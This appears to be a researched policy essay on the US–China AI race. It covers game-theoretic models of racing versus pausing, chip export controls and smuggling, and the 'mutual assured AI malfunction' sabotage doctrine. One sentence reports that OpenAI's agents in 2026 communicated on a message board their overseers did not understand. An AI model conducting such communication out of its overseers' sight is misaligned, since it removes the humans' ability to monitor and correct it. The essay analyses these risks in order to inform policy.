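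Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. A country can then expect these payoffs:

| The country | Its rival | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is careful | Is careful | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Is careful | 66 | 46 |
| Is careful | Accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and each gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both were careful. When c is 30, a country with a careful rival would lose 14 by accelerating. In general, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 16 in this example. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c and a trust dilemma if it is smaller.

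Even in a trust dilemma, a country will race if it doubts that its rival will be careful. In the example, accelerating always brings the extra 16, but it adds the loss of 30 only if the rival would have been careful. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the chance of a careful rival is above 16/30, or 53%. If c were 160 instead of 30, a chance above 10% would be enough. A worse disaster reduces the trust a country needs to hold back, but a country that is certain its rival will race will still race.

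Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. AGI could arrive in any round, and both countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. If AGI is likely to be far off, each country can keep the other careful by threatening to race forever after a breach. This only works if two careful countries earn more from ordinary AI than two racing ones, which is doubtful because faster development also brings better products to sell.

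### How bad a disaster has to be

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The usual case for racing assumes that the winner could defeat any army. The same assumption makes racing more dangerous, because losing control of a system that powerful would be catastrophic, and gaining such a decisive lead would probably require very rapid progress, with little time to develop ways of controlling it.

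They accept that a selfish government could still choose to build superintelligence. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, so it builds. If it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 5%, it would hold back.

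A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), gives a rule for when a country should hold back if its rival does. Suppose neither country gains or loses if neither builds the AI. A country that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it does not, and the chance of losing control is q. The country should hold back if qD is larger than (1 − q)W, or equivalently if q is above W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if the loss equals the gain, 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and 1% if it is 99 times the gain.

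The post responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence is no model for AGI because countries can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI already means using it. Ash thought restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". Under the post's rule, that is true only for someone who thinks extinction is at most as bad as victory is good. A reader commented that some leaders might come close to that view, since a superintelligence that cured ageing could save their own lives.

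### Four possible outcomes

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May 2026 and not yet peer-reviewed, Edward Roussel and colleagues work out how costly a disaster must be before a moratorium on superintelligence serves each country's interests. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W.
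- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both countries. A C of 5 means a loss five times as large as the value of a safe victory.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck, rather than capability, decides who wins.

In this model, each country either races or pauses. There is a 15% chance of disaster if a racing country wins and none if a pausing country wins. A country that pauses can still win, so a pause is closer to slow, fully safe development than to a permanent ban. Racing adds 0.15 to a country's capability, and its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−d/σ)), where d is its resulting lead.

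Take two equally capable countries, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory and expects 0.5. If one races instead, its chance of winning rises to 81.8%, and its expected payoff is

0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.695 − 0.123C

If C is above about 1.6, this is less than 0.5, so each country prefers to pause if the other does. If the rival races, a country expects 0.425 − 0.15C from racing and 0.182 − 0.123C from pausing, so it pauses only if C is above about 8.9. The table gives a country's payoffs for three values of C.

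| The country | Its rival | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

In the first case, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption", both countries race. In the second, "Trust", either both pause or both race. In the third, "Safe Harmony", both pause without needing to trust each other. A fourth outcome, "Subversion", can arise when one country is ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the follower races for a small chance of overtaking it.

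The same formulas suggest that a clear lead can make a pause easier. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Above 3.6 both countries pause, whereas two equal countries would still need to trust each other until C reached 8.9. Reducing the winner's advantage, W, to 0.7 also makes a pause easier, lowering the limits for two equal countries to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 while W stays at 1 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because luck then matters more.

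The 15% figure is weaker than it looks. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys that asked researchers about the overall danger from advanced AI, not how much racing adds to it. Governments will also act on their own estimates. A government that expected the same gain in speed but put the risk at 1% would race against a pausing rival unless C were above about 38.

### Evidence that fear is rising

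Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. Their first example is a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and drew more than 30,000 signatures. That October, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. In November, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and by May 2024 ten countries and the EU had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

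In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

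The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI (summary of results, 2025). In the same polling, 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% favoured the status quo (*New statement calls for not building superintelligence*). A majority still expected someone to build superhuman AI (the institute's fuller analysis, 2025).

Two of the moratorium paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, and the paper relies partly on a campaign and a poll by that institute. This does not invalidate the poll, but independent evidence would be more persuasive. The paper says a Reuters/Ipsos survey corroborated the 64% figure, but that survey dates from May 2023 and asked Americans whether AI threatened humanity's future. 61% said yes.

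More recent polls found similar results. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In a YouGov poll four months earlier, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. All of these polls covered only Americans, so they don't measure opinion in China.

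The evidence about governments is weaker still. The official actions that Roussel and colleagues describe date from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Growing public fear has therefore not led steadily to more cautious policy.

### Keeping pace with safety

Short of a full moratorium, developers could move only as fast as safety research allows. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study when two profit-seeking companies would do this without a government forcing them.

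Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable company passes it, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and this risk may grow the further that company goes past the threshold.

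A company's profit is exp(αA − βR), where A is its own capability and R its rival's. Its own progress raises profit at rate α, and its rival's lowers it at rate β, which is smaller. If both companies race, each one's profit therefore grows at rate α − β until disaster strikes. If both stay level with the safety threshold, it grows at g(α − β), with no risk of disaster. Pacing costs each company the difference, and it is worth that cost if

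effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limit is 0.5. If the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40, for each dollar of initial profit per unit of time. Racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + λ), where λ is the effective hazard. If λ is 0.3, racing is worth 0.43, so the companies race. If λ is 0.9, it is worth 0.34, so both would prefer to pace.

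Companies that prefer to pace may still race. A leader that slows down while its rival always races gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a trust dilemma. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but perpetual racing is not, because a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that always raced.

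These are very high levels of danger. If a unit of time is a year, a hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within a year. But the example assumes that racing would nearly triple profits every year. If pacing reduced annual profit growth by only five percentage points, a hazard of about 5% a year would be enough to favour pacing. The companies in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if companies took harm to others into account.

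When safety research is faster, the leader gives up less growth by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two limits fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that otherwise leads to pacing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would continue during the wait. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for real AI, or whether leading companies have already passed it.

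### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

A company can secretly train better models while appearing to keep pace. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay between developing a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only once it is deployed, so a company that cheats can build up a lead during the delay and keep it even if the rival then starts racing.

With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can last only if the delay is no longer than 0.61 units of time, or about seven months if a unit is a year. With a hazard of 0.6, the delay can be no longer than about a month. If the hazard is above the upper limit of 1, pacing can last however long the delay is. But if there is any delay, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, however high the hazard.

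Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), separates the effects of visibility and trust. In its model, stopping is permanent. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the hazard outweighs the gain from advancing alone, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. Quick, reliable information can therefore remove the dangerous equilibrium of the trust dilemma.

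If each company is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until a disaster happens. They certainly will if each has little trust that the other would ever stop. When trust is moderate, learning sooner can backfire, because each company may wait for the other to stop first. Governments would also face the risk that a rival that had stopped could start again.

Both papers model companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments command armies and have citizens to protect, so they would judge defeat and disaster differently from a company that could lose only its profits.

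### Whether governments see the danger

All these models require governments or companies to believe that racing is dangerous. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share the same view of the risks and rewards, and conclude that the outcome depends largely on that view. Another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that growing existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

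The American government, whose action plan aims for global dominance in AI, has not publicly shown that it sees a danger this large. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI, though its author is unsure what to make of this. Neither government has published an estimate of the chance of disaster that could be compared with the limits in these models.

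Company leaders have been more explicit. According to the same post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the risk at 10% or more. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Their companies are still developing more powerful models, as companies in a trust dilemma would if each expected the others to continue. However, leaders risk little by publicly supporting a joint pause while nobody expects one.

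Both governments have to fear the risk before self-interest leads them to pause. In the example with two equal countries and a C of 5, a government that accepted the 15% estimate would pause only if its rival did. A rival that put the risk at 1% would race, so both would race.

In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post, Aschenbrenner argues that even shared fear would not be enough. Governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see how much they could gain by reaching it first, and he thinks a sudden or secret breakout would be too easy for any treaty to be stable. The model by Roussel and colleagues partly answers this. Even when the winner's advantage is at its maximum, two equal countries can both prefer to pause if C is above 1.6. But the model assumes that each country knows what the other chooses in equilibrium, and a government that suspected a hidden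 project could not be sure of that.

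## Chip export controls as a way to hold a rival back

A government that doubts its rival will show restraint can try to slow the rival down. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to do this to China by limiting the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy and the machines they can use to make their own. Advanced chips are easier to control than researchers and algorithms, which cross borders easily, because only a few companies in the world can make them.

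### Who makes AI chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, but it owns no chip factories, so TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips. TSMC uses lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto discs of silicon, called wafers, with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells EUV machines. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

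Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, the US government claims authority over many goods that such factories make abroad, so it can forbid the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from making chips for a particular Chinese customer. The first Trump administration did this to Huawei, the telecom company that now designs China's leading AI chips, in 2020.

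### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Anyone selling China advanced AI chips, or the equipment to make them, needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. The chip rule covered only those that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections.

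A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped testing connection speed. Its new measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence, and so do some lower-scoring chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, for China. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the limits on chipmaking equipment at the same time. BIS said the controls were meant to keep China from buying or making advanced chips critical for military advantage.

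By December 2024, the controls had a broader aim. To delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its chip industry, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and extended its authority over equipment made abroad, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) explains.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Close allies faced no cap. Countries in a middle group, including EU members such as Poland and Austria, could each import chips worth 790 million TPP (total processing performance) between 2025 and 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) puts this at roughly 50,000 H100s, or up to twice as many for a country that adopted similar controls. American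 cloud companies with US approval could build data centres in these countries outside the cap. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed it in November 2026.

### Europe's part

Europe's greatest influence over the AI race may lie with the Dutch government, which decides what ASML can export. It has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. ASML also makes deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that uses light of a longer wavelength. The government began to require export licences for the more advanced DUV models in September 2023 and extended the requirement to two earlier models a year later. The United States had pressed for these rules, and it exempted Dutch exporters from some of its own equipment controls in return for similar Dutch ones.

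Chinese factories bought many DUV machines before the rules tightened. They can still use these machines to make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes. Chan notes that this method greatly increases the share of faulty chips and the cost of each working one.

### The H200 licences

The Trump administration also restricted the H20 in April 2025, but relented in July. In December, Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) describes the H200 as roughly six times more powerful than the H20. Officials had apparently concluded that selling China a good but older chip could slow its push for independence without giving up the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

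BIS wrote the policy into its rules in January 2026, replacing near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exporters could send China no more than half as many chips as they sold to American customers for domestic use, and could not reduce the supply available to Americans. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which also faced a 25% US tariff.

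Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) says that by May the United States had reportedly allowed ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but that the companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* later reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 a chip, 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion, but Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October.

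On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, and gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Jensen Huang, the loudest advocate of exports to China, had lost his job as chief executive the week before. He returned on 23 November with Trump's help. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain barred from China, but Chinese companies can still buy weaker products that comply with the rules. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of one such Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion at list price.

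### Rented chips

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it was not allowed to buy, for instance in a Malaysian data centre. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have left this gap open on purpose. The gap let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept them as customers of American cloud services, and gave Washington something to restrict later. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, 2026).

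A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced it, using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, whereas the largest American data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to chips already installed. Data centres that were already renting out more than the limit to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts some systems that recommend products or videos. It also requires licences for advanced chips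 sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company and the exporter files monthly reports.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers rented chips used to train models for Chinese companies, so those companies could not avoid it by having someone else do the training. But BIS may lack the authority to enforce the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one.

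### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. Indictments and press investigations describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China.

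To estimate the total from known cases, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10 to 80%. It made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China, where reselling these chips is legal, and the number of chips each one sold. Combining the two methods gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have come from smuggled chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had earlier estimated 452,000, which is well within Epoch AI's range. Both estimates build on the same 2024 study of the black market, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

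Trade records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Copied answers

Chip controls do not stop distillation, because a developer needs only access to a stronger model to copy its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Chan reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have found similar campaigns, which used many accounts to hide who was behind them. Chan also reports that the American companies now share information to prevent such campaigns.

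Distillation helps a company with few chips because some of the compute-heavy work has already gone into the stronger model. But the improvement is limited, and developers still need compute to train the new model and serve it to customers. If American companies blocked distillation completely, China's shortage of chips would probably matter more.

### What China can make itself

Chinese designers supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, and Huawei accounted for about half of that share, according to figures Chan cites. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the market. Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and another designer, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 chips.

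These numbers overstate China's strength because its chips are less powerful. David Feith, who defends the controls in a paper for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He adds that Huawei's 950PR still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's. Without foreign memory, the share could fall to around 1% by 2028.

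China's main problem is manufacturing. Chan reports that SMIC (the country's leading chip manufacturer), Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. SMIC is testing a Chinese DUV machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine. Chan thinks commercial use of the EUV machine is probably years away.

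Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Companies that want the rules relaxed have a reason to complain of a shortage, but rising prices support their claim. According to CNA, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier.

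Beijing also contributed to this shortage by keeping chips out. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had compute equivalent to about two million H100s at the end of 2025. The chips Beijing was blocking, which were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, would add almost a third to that.

### Does a longer lead make the leader more careful?

Supporters of the controls argue that a longer lead lets the United States develop AI more carefully. In Armstrong's race model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams. If e is 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.6. But controls can make the follower more hostile. If e rose to 0.75 as a result, safety would fall back to 0.4.

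The controls have left China with fewer good chips than it would otherwise have. Chan, who is wary of relying heavily on them, agrees that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term. It is less clear that they have produced a long lead, since most estimates put the best Chinese models only months behind. The US government has not tied the controls to safety. BIS does not require American developers to use the extra time for testing, and the companies have increased their spending.

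Critics reply that the controls push China to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. Chan compares this effort to the Manhattan Project and thinks the controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term.

When Washington allowed sales of the H200 to China, Beijing limited imports and asked companies to prefer Chinese processors for running models. This suggests that American pressure is not the only thing driving China to develop its own chips, so lifting the controls is unlikely to end its chip programme. Critics can still argue that the controls made Beijing distrust American suppliers in the first place.

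The controls also appear to provoke retaliation. In December 2024, China responded to wider chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry again threatened countermeasures after the November 2026 rule. Trump and Xi then held a friendly summit, and a week after the threat China extended its suspension of the minerals ban. So far the chip dispute has not stopped the two governments from dealing with each other.

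The next two years should provide better evidence. If the United States enforces the rule on rented chips and the gap between American and Chinese models widens, supporters will have been right that controls can give the United States more time. They would still have to show that American developers used that time, for instance to test models for longer before release. If the gap stays the same while Huawei's output rises well above Epoch AI's forecast, the critics' case would be much stronger. Changes in the gap alone would not be enough to decide who is right, because better algorithms or more copying could also narrow it.

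So far, the controls have slowed China but not the race as a whole. American companies lead at the frontier, and the controls don't limit how much they build at home. The controls may even help them go faster, because TSMC can make only so many advanced chips, and American customers can buy the ones China can't.

### Chips as something to bargain with

The controls could help moderate the race if the United States offered to relax them in exchange for restraint by both sides. Beijing seems to care enough about the controls for this to be worth trying. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that stopping the spiral of new export controls was very important for China.

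The two governments already bargain this way over trade. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China suspended its minerals ban in November 2025 as part of a truce with the United States, and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. China also has something to offer, since it makes 99% of the world's raw gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). But the published conditions for H200 sales covered supply, screening, testing and a tariff, and none required China or the buyers to develop AI more cautiously.

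The United States cannot take back chips it has sold if China breaks an agreement. Renting out chips would give it more leverage, because a data centre can cut off a customer at once. Under the November rule, Washington could license Chinese companies to rent more compute abroad for as long as China kept to an agreement. Chinese leaders might reasonably refuse to let their companies depend on computers that a foreign government can switch off, and Washington would need some way to check how the companies used them.

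China would also have to believe that the United States would keep its side of the deal. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule, and WilmerHale takes that announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government. Eight days later, Trump helped one of the rule's most prominent natural opponents return as head of Nvidia. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that Beijing was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted.

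The offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve. If Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei is right, the United States will still have a great deal to offer in 2028. If China solves its problems with EUV machines and memory sooner, Washington will have less to trade and may regret not asking for restraint earlier.

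## Deterring a rival's project with the threat of sabotage

Export controls slow a rival by keeping parts from it, but a government that thought its rival was close to superintelligence could go further and threaten to damage the project itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They expect powerful states to make such threats, and call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because either could still destroy the other in return.

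### How the threat would work

The argument assumes that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others. On that assumption, China would rather risk a war than let the United States develop it alone. As Wildeford and Delaney describe the argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, the United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China, so the two countries would settle on slower progress for both.

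The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers. Other states would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. At each step, the country running the project could still back down.

MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack as nuclear deterrence does. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reject the objection that a country might not know who had sabotaged its project, because it would lose the project either way. But MAIM still has demanding conditions. Rivals must be able to see the project, tell when it becomes dangerous and damage it, and they must be willing to accept the consequences. The country under threat must also believe that its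 rivals will leave it alone if it holds back.

### Seeing the project

Satellites can photograph missile silos, and early-warning systems detect a launch within minutes. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings too big and hot to put underground easily. But a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are serving customers or designing a new model. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers may learn to spread their work over many sites or conceal it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals' poor view of each other's AI is itself dangerous.

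Spies could find out more, since security at most AI companies is lax. They might still miss important developments, because even a company's own leaders can miss them. In early July 2026, for example, OpenAI's leaders did not understand what its agents were doing on the agents' message board.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives only his own views, David Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs a working threat to obtain inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can start with espionage and add inspections later. That could work while AI companies are easy to spy on. Spying would become harder if the companies protected their secrets better, which they have good commercial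 reasons to do.

### Telling when it becomes dangerous

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if its developer never intended that. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can keep improving it after training. A country could therefore advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

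Abecassis also thinks an intelligence recursion is a very late point to intervene. If it led to superintelligence within days or weeks, rivals might not react in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, this would take months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines. Nobody has observed a recursion, so these projections are untested.

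They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But the United States and a rival would both recognise a nationwide blackout, while they might never agree on when AI had gone from helping researchers to replacing them.

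### Damaging it

Sabotage has to set a project back far enough to matter, whereas nuclear retaliation does not have to work perfectly, because a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already cause a long enough delay, because frontier projects depend on a few large sites and a fragile supply of chips. Protecting these sites and the chip supply would take time and money away from research.

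According to the MIRI essay, sabotage would probably delay a project but not stop it. Developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged model and replace damaged hardware. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Abecassis has also taken part in exercises in which American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects. The projects slowed down, but he had not yet seen one stop. He admits that this is limited evidence, and the results of such exercises depend heavily on their designers' assumptions.

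The more a country hopes to gain from a project, the less likely the threat of delay is to deter it. Suppose a government values reaching superintelligence first at 100, would lose 10 if the project failed, and gets 0 if it holds back. Holding back would be the better choice only if sabotage had more than about a 91% chance of stopping the project. If rivals would also do 50 worth of damage elsewhere, whether or not the project survived, that threshold would fall to about 45%. Strategists call the threat to stop the project deterrence by denial, and the threat to do damage elsewhere deterrence by punishment. Abecassis fears that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

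Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the threat would also weaken over time. Destroying data centres does not undo improvements in algorithms and chip design, so developers may eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced AI without huge data centres. Governments could also protect their projects much better, partly by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in software. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked, a rival could only carry out the threat with missiles.

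Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would prevent a destabilising project for some years, until states could agree on a system that is easier to verify. Even a country determined to continue would have to spend resources protecting its project from sabotage, which would slow its research.

### Accepting the cost

A country considering sabotage is still at peace and could lose a great deal, whereas one that has just suffered a nuclear attack may have little left to lose by retaliating. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings as proof that vague threats work, but those warnings could also deter China from sabotaging an American project. They also compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond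 with.

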